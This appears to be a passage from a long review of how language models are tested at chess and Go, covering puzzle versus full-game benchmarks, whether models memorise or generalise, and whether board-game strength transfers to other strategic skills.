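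In a smaller test, the researchers checked whether models recognised boards by their appearance. They rotated or mirrored ten problems per model, or swapped the colours. Accuracy did not fall, which is mild evidence that the models had not memorised the boards. But after a half turn of the board, the models chose the equivalent move only 60% of the time, so their answers depended partly on the board's orientation.

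### Naming a threat and judging its value

A move that puts a group in atari threatens to capture it, but the threat is not always worth making. Go players call the move sente if the opponent has to answer locally. If the group is small, the opponent may gain more by playing elsewhere.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, tested whether a language model can tell these cases apart. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. In the first position of each pair, a certain move gives atari, and KataGo gives it an average win rate of 48.0%, close to the 52.9% for a good alternative. In the second, the moved stone gives the threatened group an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer atari and its average win rate drops to 4.6%, against 48.6% for the alternative. In another 500 positions, the move gives a real atari that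 the opponent can ignore, and its average win rate is 3.8%.

The model was the 7-billion-parameter LoGos, further trained on Go terms, win rates and commentary. It labelled the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs, and called it atari in both for 58.1%. It was also less accurate with larger groups, perhaps because it had trouble counting their liberties.

Chen and colleagues compared these labels with the model's own predicted win rates. They counted a preference only if the predicted win rate was above 50% for one move and below 50% for the other, which happened in about one case in ten. The counts below come from their percentages.

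| Position | KataGo's view of the move | Model preferred it after calling it atari | Model preferred it after not calling it atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real atari, needs an answer | About as good as the alternative | 72 of 75 | 9 of 22 |
| Not atari | Much worse | 59 of 65 | 11 of 22 |
| Real atari, can be ignored | Much worse | 19 of 26 | 5 of 19 |

The second row shows that when the model wrongly called a move atari, it nearly always preferred that move to one that KataGo rated far higher. The wrong label may have led the model to prefer the move, or something about the shape may have caused both errors. Supplying the correct label in the prompt and checking whether the preference changes would help distinguish these explanations. The study covers one specially trained model, so it does not show that general-purpose models make the same error.

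### Estimating a rating from the moves

Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, trained a program to estimate a Go or chess player's rank from a game or two, as strong players often can. It combines an existing neural network's estimate of playing strength, the player's average loss per move according to an engine, and the probability that networks that imitate human players of different ranks would have chosen the player's moves.

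The program sorts Go players into 11 groups, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, and chess players into eight groups of 200 rating points, from 1000 to 2599. From a single game, it came within one group of the right answer 82.8% of the time in Go and 78.8% in chess. Its accuracy at naming the exact group depended on whether the games all came from one player:

| Games | Go: various players in a group | Go: one player | Chess: various players in a group | Chess: one player |
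|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| 15 | 89.4% | 63.2% | 78.1% | 60.4% |

Mixing games from several players makes the task easier because individual strengths and weaknesses average out. The one-player columns are the relevant ones for rating a language model, and the results in them improve slowly after the first five games.

With 15 games, estimating strength from moves is no better than counting wins and losses can be. If a chess player's opponents have accurate ratings and are evenly matched with the player, the results of 15 games should identify the right 200-point group about two thirds of the time. But arranging even matches requires a rough idea of the player's strength, and one result provides very little evidence of it. The moves are most useful at the start, when a tester needs to choose suitable opponents.

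Neubauer found the same pattern in Go with a program that uses KataGo's internal analysis of each move. Overall, the program predicted results about as well as Glicko-2, which uses only wins and losses. It did better for players with few earlier games, with an average log-likelihood of −0.55 against −0.64. This means it typically gave the actual result a probability of about 58%, compared with 53% for Glicko-2. Neubauer estimates that an ordinary rating system needs around ten games for decent accuracy.

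Average loss was a poor guide to rank. When Kuboki and colleagues removed it from their program, accuracy with 20 games from various players went from 91.7% to 91.9% in Go and from 86.2% to 85.0% in chess. They suspect that losses vary too much from game to game, especially in the middle of a game. The human-imitating networks helped more. Unexpectedly, a network set to 1 dan was better than one set to 7 dan at separating 8-dan from 9-dan players, because the best players choose more moves that a 1 dan would not consider.

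These programs learned from human games, so their estimates for language models need checking. A model may play like an expert for twenty moves and then lose its queen because it misread the board, a combination rare in people. The programs also ignore forfeits. Running them on games by models that already have engine-anchored ratings would show whether the two methods agree.

### Where positions and games disagree

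Single positions provide more information per dollar than full games. Wen and colleagues paid at most about $0.09 per question, or $315 for all 3,500. The same amount would pay for about 21 of GPT-5.6-Sol's games in the QUEEN study, at $15 each. Every model also faces the same positions, whereas in full games a weak player soon reaches positions that a strong player would have avoided.

Fixed positions can leak into training data, which is one reason Kolasani and colleagues prefer full games. Wen and colleagues can generate new questions from a large supply of positions, although their puzzles come from a public database. *TsuGO* draws partly on classical problem collections, which are harder to replace.

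A player given a puzzle also knows that there is something to find. In a full game, the player has to notice the opportunity without being prompted, keep the advantage afterward, and give legal moves until the end. A developer could raise a small model's puzzle score by training it on puzzles alone, without teaching it to do any of this.

Single positions and full games usually rank models the same way when the differences between them are large. Reasoning models do better than other models both on *ChessQA* and in full games against a random player. The puzzles in the QUEEN study and the positions in KataGo-Bench-1K also ranked models much as full games did.

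DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception. It was near the top of the *ChessQA* chart but last among the 15 reasoning models that Kolasani and colleagues ranked against the random player. The two rankings compared different groups of models on different tasks. R1 had to give one answer per position in *ChessQA*, while in the games it had to keep submitting moves in the right format. It forfeited more than half of those games.

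## Does the model play, or recall games it was trained on?

People who say that a language model has memorised chess can mean several things. The model may recall whole games or openings and continue a sequence of moves from its training text. It may recall single positions and a good move for each. It may have learned patterns from many examples, such as the usual ways to attack a castled king, and apply them to positions it has never seen. Or its developers may have deliberately trained it on game data.

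Deliberately training a model on games can teach it to recall moves, use patterns, or both. A model that relies on recall should get different results from one that relies on patterns once a game leaves known positions. The table compares both with calculating moves from the rules.

| How the model finds a move | Known opening | New position from an ordinary game | Position unlike any ordinary game |
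|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of games or openings | Good moves | Sudden collapse | Collapse |
| Recall of single positions | Good moves, even after an unusual move order | Collapse | Collapse |
| Learned patterns | Good moves | Mostly good moves | Worse moves as the position gets stranger |
| Calculation from the rules | Good moves | Good moves | Legal, sensible moves, perhaps after more work |

A player can mix these methods, as people do, so an experiment can usually show only how much a model depends on each.

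### How soon a game leaves known positions

If Kolasani and colleagues are right that full games are hard to memorise, play must soon reach positions outside the training data. Games against their random player reach such positions almost immediately, and a model that is not given the earlier moves cannot simply continue a game from its training data.

More sensible play also seems to reach new positions soon. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among Stockfish's three best moves. They looked up each position in a Lichess database of 2.7 million games between strong players. New positions began to appear after about move nine, and the share of known positions was lowest around move 30. But some popular lines stay in the database for more than thirty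 moves, so a model trained on many games could occasionally recall much of a game.

The other measurement uses ordinary players' games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 Lichess games with a training set of 10 million others. The games contributed an average of 62 positions each, of which only about nine (14.7%) were also in the training set, mostly from the first few moves.

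Results from Google's *Game Arena* are consistent with this. Stockfish evaluated the models' positions as roughly even early on, and their winning chances diverged in the middlegame. The ratings therefore mostly reflect play after the opening. The second tournament, which used set openings, is a weaker test of recall than it may seem, because such popular openings surely appeared in the models' training data.

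Remembering games and positions therefore cannot explain a good result over a whole game. But a new position can resemble thousands of old ones, so the model could still be relying on learned patterns.

### A strong chess network that does not search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how well networks can play chess using learned patterns alone. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, then trained networks to predict those 15.3 billion evaluations. To choose a move, a network scores each legal move in the current position and picks the highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

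The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues write that the number of new positions "rules out memorization". That is correct for recall of positions, but the network still learned its skill from a huge number of similar examples.

The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* offers three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. The network tended to switch between several winning moves without finishing the game. When both the network and Stockfish rated the network's five best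 moves as more than 99% certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them, so the ratings include a little help from an engine.

The same study measured how much search adds to a network's play. AlphaZero's move-choosing network was rated 1777 alone and 2470 with a search of 400 simulations. For Leela Chess Zero, the ratings were 2292 and 2858. Search added roughly 570 to 690 points, but a network could play well without it.

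### What deliberate training does to a rating

Language models have learned from chess records for years. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well by continuing the record of a made-up chess game. This would be hard to explain unless its training text contained many records of real games.

Experiments with open models show that training on chess data can greatly improve play. Junkin and Nathanson trained a small Llama model on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. On about 12,800 positions outside the training set, the share in which it chose the best move rose from 0.6% to about 58%. In *ChessArena*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on chess ranked fifth, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B ranked 34th, ten places below a player that moved at random. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in Go, where LoGos, a model trained on the game, far outscored the general-purpose models.

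Models deliberately trained on games do play better, so the training doesn't make their ratings false, but a higher rating may not mean better reasoning. If one company's model is 500 points stronger than another's, the first company may have built a better reasoner, or it may have included more chess in the training data. Companies seldom publish that data, so outsiders usually can't tell which. A change in the data could also explain why GPT-5.5 plays so much worse than GPT-5.1, though nobody has shown that it does.

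### KinGPT

Tang took the opposite approach and built a model that could have learned almost nothing except chess patterns. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of its competitors. It reads and writes text one character at a time and was trained only on positions and best moves.

Tang trained three versions: KinGPT-Woodpecker on 13.3 million Lichess puzzle positions, KinGPT-Beaver on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, and KinGPT-Chimera on both sets. Tang removed the test positions from the puzzle data.

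The main test used 300 chess puzzles, 100 each with a forced checkmate in one, two and three moves. Each move the solver must find counts as one position, which gives 600 positions in total. A move counted as correct if it matched the Lichess solution or led to checkmate equally fast. ChessGPT, the main competing model, is a version of the general language model RedPajama that other researchers had trained further on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites.

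| Model | Parameters | Correct positions | Complete puzzles | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | 84.6% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 25 million | 81.7% | 71.9% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 25 million | 2.2% | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | 27.9% | 16.1% | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 3 billion | 21.3% | 10.9% | 76.3% |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 1.2% | 1.1% | 19.3% |

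The accuracy figures are the midpoints of 99% intervals, which makes very low scores look slightly higher than they were. KinGPT-Beaver's 2.2%, for example, corresponds to 10 correct positions out of 600.

KinGPT-Woodpecker's lead over ChessGPT is far too large to be chance. Recall of exact positions cannot explain it, because the test positions were not in the training data. However, Lichess puzzles repeat the same mating patterns with small differences, so a training set of 13 million puzzles probably includes something close to any new one.

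ChessGPT's creators treated its success on checkmate-in-one puzzles as evidence that it understood the rules. They reported that its score rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. In Tang's test, the same kind of hint raised ChessGPT-Base's score only from 27.9% to 30.5%. Tang suspects that the model is sensitive to the prompt or the difficulty of the puzzles. Difficulty is a likely cause, since five sixths of Tang's positions came from the longer puzzles.

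#### Puzzle training against game training

The gap between KinGPT-Woodpecker's 81.7% and KinGPT-Beaver's 2.2% is weak evidence that learning from games does not teach a model to solve puzzles. KinGPT-Woodpecker had 244 times as many positions to learn from, and KinGPT-Beaver had not learned which moves were legal. If each example takes about 70 characters, KinGPT-Beaver was trained on each of its positions about 6,500 times, compared with roughly 500 times for KinGPT-Woodpecker. Repeating a small set of positions that often encourages rote learning.

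The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Training another version on 54,681 puzzle positions would separate them. Tang acknowledges that the result does not directly count against ChessLLM, which learned from a much larger set of game positions. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on ordinary games also solved almost all its puzzles, so game positions can evidently teach puzzle-solving if there are enough of them.

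#### The comparison with C1-4B

Tang also compared KinGPT-Chimera with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model that its developers trained on chess puzzles and rewarded for finding the best move. C1-4B writes out reasoning before it answers and uses 178 tokens on average, while KinGPT uses 10. On the first moves of puzzles from 20 themes, KinGPT-Chimera scored 70.3% and C1-4B scored 53.6%. KinGPT scored higher on 18 of the themes, including pins and forks, which beginners learn early.

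The two models were tested on different puzzles. C1-4B's developers had not published their sample, so Tang drew a new one of 100 puzzles per theme and used the developers' results for C1-4B. The width of the intervals implies that those results cover only 25 puzzles per theme. Tang's text gives C1-4B's average as 48.1%, but the table gives 53.6%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points or more between the models, but a difference in difficulty between the samples could explain part of it.

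#### What the KinGPT results establish

Tang's results support the claim that pattern-matching is enough to get scores as high as those of chess-trained language models. They do not show how ChessGPT or C1-4B chooses its moves, so they do not support Tang's stronger conclusion that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of such models.

If a tiny model with no other abilities can solve most of the puzzles, a high puzzle score is poor evidence that a larger model understands chess in any deeper sense. A high score also doesn't guarantee good play over a full game. C1-4B lost all 32 of its games in the QUEEN study, and Tang tested KinGPT only on puzzles.

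In another part of the study, Tang gave RedPajama up to ten attempts. After each wrong answer, a checking program explained why it was wrong and listed the remaining legal moves. The score rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. In a position with 33 legal moves, like one of Tang's examples, ten different random guesses would include the one correct move 30% of the time. RedPajama's improvement could therefore have come entirely from the program, without any gain in chess knowledge.

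### Positions that no ordinary game would reach

Pleiss and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 1,500 chess positions, split equally into known, near and random groups. Each known position occurred at least 1,000 times in the Lichess database of strong players' games. For the near positions, the researchers played ten random moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the random positions, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The models received each position as a FEN line, without a list of legal moves, and had one attempt.

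The table shows the results for OpenAI's models. The average loss, in centipawns, leaves out illegal moves.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal: known | Illegal: near | Illegal: random | Loss: known | Loss: near | Loss: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
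| GPT-5 (moderate) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 186 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, followed the same pattern. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in known positions to 8.2% in near positions and 51.6% in random ones. Claude's rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and then 72.0%. The 72.0% is partly due to a length limit that cut off 200 of Claude's 500 replies. Of the other 300, 54.3% were illegal.

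The steady decline is what we would expect if the models relied on learned patterns. Without extended reasoning, the GPT models' legal moves in random positions were no better than randomly chosen legal moves. But centipawn losses are hard to compare between groups of positions. An opening position usually offers many reasonable moves, so even a random move loses little, whereas a poor move loses a lot in a position full of undefended pieces.

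Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. But the rule that a player must get out of check applied far more often in the random positions. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of them, compared with 3.4% of the near positions and 0.4% of the known ones. Being in check makes most otherwise legal moves illegal.

The headline rates of illegal moves reflect both unfamiliar positions and the difficulty of getting out of check. Depending on the model, positions with a check produced 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random group. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave an illegal move in 21.9% of random positions when it was in check and in only 0.9% when it was not. Checks do not explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% in near positions to 51.7% in random ones when the researchers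 counted only positions without a check.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, since each extra token helped less in unfamiliar positions. But extra tokens could also help less there because the positions are harder. Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss, with illegal moves included, by 77% in known positions, 65% in random positions and 85% in near positions, which were not in the database. GPT-5 also used about five times as many tokens in random positions as in known ones, which suggests that it calculated more when positions were less familiar.

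### Chess960 and Horde

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, which makes most opening knowledge useless but leaves the aim of the game unchanged. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used it in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* to test a network with 270 million parameters. They trained it to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, and removed from the training data all positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

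The network's moves were mostly legal even on unfamiliar boards. On 1,000 ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal. The share was 96.45% on Chess960 starting positions, 97.2% on boards with more pieces of one type than a normal set contains, and 90.2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. On puzzles with extra pieces, its only illegal moves were of pinned pieces, which would have exposed its own king to check. This network, like the general-purpose models, therefore seems to be weak at following the rules that protect the king.

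The network's ability to play well carried over less than its ability to follow the rules. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and Stockfish at skill levels 0 to 4, with 100 games per pairing. Each rating is relative to the average of its own tournament.

| Player | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish level 4 | 205 | 240 |
| Stockfish level 3 | 114 | 169 |
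| Stockfish level 2 | −27 | 14 |
| Stockfish level 1 | −126 | −86 |
| Stockfish level 0 | −253 | −227 |
| Network | 88 | −110 |

In ordinary chess, the network was 105 points above the average of the five Stockfish levels. In Chess960, it was 132 points below, a fall of about 237 points. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network lost strength in the middle of the game, not just in the opening.

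On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings were almost the same, at 1550 in ordinary fast games and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues think this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and remembered openings, so both sides play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in either game. The comparison is rough because the two Lichess ratings come from different groups of players, but the explanation is plausible.

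The researchers also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but finished last against a version of Stockfish adapted to the game. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 as White. It had learned that capturing pieces is usually good, which suits Black's aim in Horde, but it had not been trained to play with only pawns.

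A tester could rate a language model in both ordinary chess and Chess960, and use the difference to estimate how much of its strength depends on familiar positions. The same ladder of opponents seems to work for both games, since the gap between Stockfish's levels 0 and 4 was 458 points in ordinary chess and 467 in Chess960.

### The same game in disguise

Changing the description of a game while keeping its structure tests whether a model depends on familiar wording. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) does this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, the players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the winner is the first to hold three that add up to 30. The numbers fit on a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30, so each position matches one in tic-tac-toe.

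The table shows how often each model chose an optimal move against a perfect opponent, over 100 games per version.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Number version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

If the models had depended on remembered pictures of the tic-tac-toe board, all of them should have done worse with numbers. Two did, but three did slightly better. Rada and Lisý also checked summaries of the models' reasoning for the name of the original game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in only 25.6% of cases, but still played almost perfectly.

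However, a model can recognise a game without naming it and then use a strategy it already knows. Tic-tac-toe is also small enough for a model to work through the possibilities in writing. Success at the number version is good evidence that a model doesn't depend on how the game is presented, but little evidence of how it chooses a chess move. A tester can avoid familiar games by generating new ones, as *GENSTRAT* (2026) does with 50 games.

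The only published test of language models on an altered Go board seems to be a small check in *TsuGO* with rotated and mirrored problems. LoGos tends to answer a life-and-death problem with an ordinary full-game move, as one would expect if it applied patterns from full games to a local puzzle, but the team gives only one example, which is very little evidence.

A better Go test would be easy to build. A tester could use a 17 by 17 board, which keeps the rules the same but changes the distances between corners and sides that standard openings depend on. The tester could also start the game from a random but balanced arrangement of stones. KataGo can play on boards of other sizes, so it could still be the opponent and evaluate the moves.

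### Human players also rely on patterns

Learned patterns are a large part of human skill too. Strong chess players recognise familiar groups of pieces, which psychologists call chunks, and think of good moves before they start calculating. We still consider a grandmaster to be playing when they have seen similar positions before. Pleiss and colleagues accept that people would probably also choose worse moves on random boards, and people seem to play less well without familiar openings, judging by Chess960 ratings on Lichess.

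This is a good answer to the objection that a model with learned patterns only imitates play, but it does not settle what the model can do when those patterns don't apply. A person who knows the rules can still work from them, even if slowly. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for double checks on a board. When unfamiliar letters replaced the usual piece symbols, both groups became slower, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

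GPT-5 with moderate reasoning came close to that standard in random positions without a check, where it took longer but almost always moved legally. It did not come close with minimal reasoning, so a model's ability to work from the rules depends partly on how much reasoning the tester allows.

The human comparison is also incomplete. Recognising a double check is much easier than choosing a legal move on a crowded random board, and nobody has yet tested people on the positions that Pleiss and colleagues used. Without that test, we cannot tell how much of the models' decline is a failure to generalise and how much is due to the ordinary difficulty of a strange position.

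## Does strength at a board game indicate general strategic ability?

Google and others who publish game ratings for language models often hope to learn about more than games. They reason that a model with a higher chess or Go rating than another will probably also plan better in other tasks, such as managing a project or negotiating a contract.

If model A has a higher rating at a board game than model B, this indicates that A is better at another strategic task only if whatever makes A better at the game also helps it with that task, which psychologists call transfer. The gap in ratings must not come from A's developer having trained it on the game, and the game must share the features that make the other task hard.

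Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as driving one car and then another, from far transfer, between skills as different as Latin and mathematics. They favour the common-elements theory, under which the amount of transfer depends on how many features two tasks share. Chess and Go share few with a typical negotiation:

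| | Chess and Go | Negotiating a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Both players see the whole position | Each side hides its limits |
| Parties | Two | Often several, who can form alliances |
| Interests | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides can gain |
| Communication | None needed | Offers, promises and threats |
| Rules | Fixed | Terms and laws can change |

Chess and Go don't test anything in the right-hand column. They do test the ability to look several steps ahead while the situation changes, which a negotiator also needs, so some transfer is plausible.

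### The correlation with programming

The most direct evidence for a link is in the appendix of *LLM CHESS*, where Kolasani and colleagues compared models' chess ratings with the same models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.686, with a p-value of 0.0888. If chess and programming scores were unrelated, a sample of this size would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

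The appendix does not give the number of models, but the two figures determine it. For a correlation $r$ among $n$ models, the test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

The published p-value matches a correlation of $r = 0.686$ only if the sample was seven models ($n = 7$). The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

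The seven points provide less evidence than seven separate models would. Six of the eight configurations that played the engine were o3-mini and o4-mini at three reasoning settings each, so at least five of the points come from those two models. More reasoning usually improves both chess and programming, and that alone could produce much of the correlation. Kolasani and colleagues reasonably conclude that their test draws on reasoning ability. Many more models would be needed to support the stronger claim that a chess rating predicts how different models will compare at other tasks.

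A larger sample would still have to deal with general progress. Newer models usually have more computation and better training behind them, which raises their scores on almost every test. Suppose that chess and programming scores each have a correlation of 0.83 with general progress and nothing else in common. They would then have a correlation of 0.83 × 0.83, or about 0.69, with each other. A partial correlation removes this effect:

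$$r_{cp \cdot g} = \frac{r_{cp} - r_{cg}\,r_{pg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{cg}^2)(1 - r_{pg}^2)}}$$

Here $c$ is the chess rating, $p$ the programming score and $g$ a measure of general ability. In the example the numerator is zero, so the chess rating would add nothing to the general measure's prediction of the programming score.

If general ability raises both scores, a high chess rating is still a sign of general ability, but there are exceptions large enough that judging models by their chess ratings can badly mislead. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is rated about level with the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol, and GPT-5.5 is rated far below the older GPT-5.1.

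A model can also be much stronger in one field than in another. Kolasani and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better than 89% of competitors on the programming site Codeforces, while the newer o3, at its low setting, played chess only a little better than the average chess.com user.

### What training on a game does elsewhere

Stockfish and KataGo play at a superhuman level and can do nothing else, so strength at a game does not require general ability. A language model's chess skill might still indicate general ability if it came from general training, but that is possible only if the developer did not train the model for chess. KinGPT, which has 25 million parameters and no other abilities, solved most of its puzzles, and QUEEN lost every game once its researchers removed the engine network.

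*ChessArena* trained Qwen3-8B on conversations about chess and games from its own platform, then used Stockfish's evaluations as rewards. The model's rating in the platform's closed pool rose from 1335 to 1776, compared with 1686 for GPT-4.1 and 1654 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same conditions. The interval around its rating is wide, 1593 to 1959, but it was at least competitive at chess with much larger general-purpose models, and few people would conclude that it could plan a project as well as those models could.

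The model's skill was narrow even within chess. When the researchers took away the list of legal moves, its score for move quality fell from 41.1% to −1.2%, about the same as a player choosing legal moves at random. They suspected that it still relied on memorisation. It did show near transfer, though, as its accuracy at identifying the piece on a given square rose from 36% to 79% without any training on that task.

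The researchers also reported some far transfer, with gains on LiveCodeBench, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports similar results for a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images. After training on simple arcade games such as Snake, the model improved at Atari games it had never played and on reasoning tests that use images. Training on two games helped more than training on either alone. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that training through games improved scores in mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

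How much learning one skill improves a model at other tasks seems to depend on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores. Those trained through reinforcement learning also did well outside mathematics, while those trained to copy worked solutions often got worse at other tasks. Two models could therefore reach the same chess rating by different methods, with only one improving at other tasks.

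A game's result does not distinguish reasoning that would work elsewhere from tricks that work only in that game. To address this problem, *Stratagem* adds rewards for reasoning in abstract terms and for developing that reasoning during play. Ratings use only game results, so they cannot make this distinction either.

### Chess skill and cognitive ability in people

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between people's chess skill and their fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new kinds of problem. The correlation was 0.32 in groups of unranked players and 0.14 in ranked groups.

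These correlations are too weak to predict much about individuals. If both abilities follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.24 means that the better of two randomly chosen players is also the better reasoner about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among ranked players, the figure is about 54%. Part of the drop may arise because ranked players are all fairly good, and a narrower range of skill lowers the correlation. A comparison of only the leading language models would have the same problem.

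Chess players score higher on average than non-players in overall cognitive ability. Sala and Gobet put the gap at half a standard deviation, so a random player would outscore a random non-player about 64% of the time. But the gap may exist because people who reason well are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

The gap can be much larger on tasks that resemble chess. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) compared 25 strong players, with an average international rating of 2405, with 25 psychology students. One task was the Tower of London, in which people plan how to rearrange balls on pegs. The players solved 97.6% of the problems and the students 72.0%. On three other questions, which had tempting wrong answers, the players got 69.4% right and the students 25.2%.

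These results fit the common-elements theory, since the researchers chose both tasks for their similarity to thinking in chess. But the results do not show that chess caused the difference, and an earlier study that limited thinking time found no gap on the same planning task. *The effect of chess on cognition* used a wider set of tests and found a significant difference between 19 players and 19 other people on only one of 27 measures. Chance alone would produce between one and two such differences on average.

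### Do chess lessons improve other skills?

Experiments can separate the effect of playing chess from the traits of people who choose to play it. Sala and Gobet combined studies of chess lessons with similar studies of music and memory training. The table gives the benefits in standard deviations. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one takes up a different new activity, to account for any boost that the excitement of doing something new might give.

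| Training | All studies | Passive control | Active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Chess studies appear to show a respectable overall benefit, but nearly all of them lacked an active control group. In studies of music and memory training, most of the benefit disappeared when researchers included one.

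Sala and Gobet then ran two school experiments with active control groups, described in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). The first involved 233 pupils in Italy. After adjustment for age and earlier results, pupils who learned chess averaged 1.64 out of 6 on a mathematics test, compared with 1.75 for those who learned checkers and 1.83 for those who had only ordinary lessons. The differences were not significant.

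The second experiment included Go. Of three classes, with 52 pupils in all, one had chess lessons, one had Go lessons and one had ordinary teaching. The games took up some of the time meant for mathematics and science. The adjusted averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for ordinary teaching. Because each group was a single class, a difference between the classes could explain Go's low score. The result does not support the idea that Go improves mathematics.

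In the largest trial, held in England, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) studied more than 4,000 children and found no effect of chess lessons on mathematics, reading or science. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools* describes a 30-hour course and a trial in 100 schools, where children took the tests a year after the lessons ended.

Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, object that the delay could have hidden a short-term benefit. They also note that about half the pupils scored above 75% in mathematics, which limited how much scores could improve. Both points are fair, although Foley belonged to the charity that gave the lessons. The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting benefit, but weaker evidence against a small or temporary one.

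Children and language models learn so differently that these results are only a loose guide. Thirty hours of lessons is also very little compared with training on millions of positions. But studies of models also need an active control group. To find out what chess training adds, researchers should compare the trained model with a copy given just as much training on something else. Ma and colleagues came closest to this when they varied only the amount of Go data in LoGos's training and found little difference in its general scores.

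### Learning an unfamiliar board game

Chess and Go are among the most common games in a model's training text. The research group Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because it is relatively obscure, for *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). In this mostly card-based game, a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The part Epoch AI used takes a person two to four hours to play.

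GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played it 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes between playthroughs. Epoch AI told them that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, so they could use the rest to experiment. All three scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21, and none improved over the 30 playthroughs.

Their main tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's version of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. An in-game day ends when the deck is empty.

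| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

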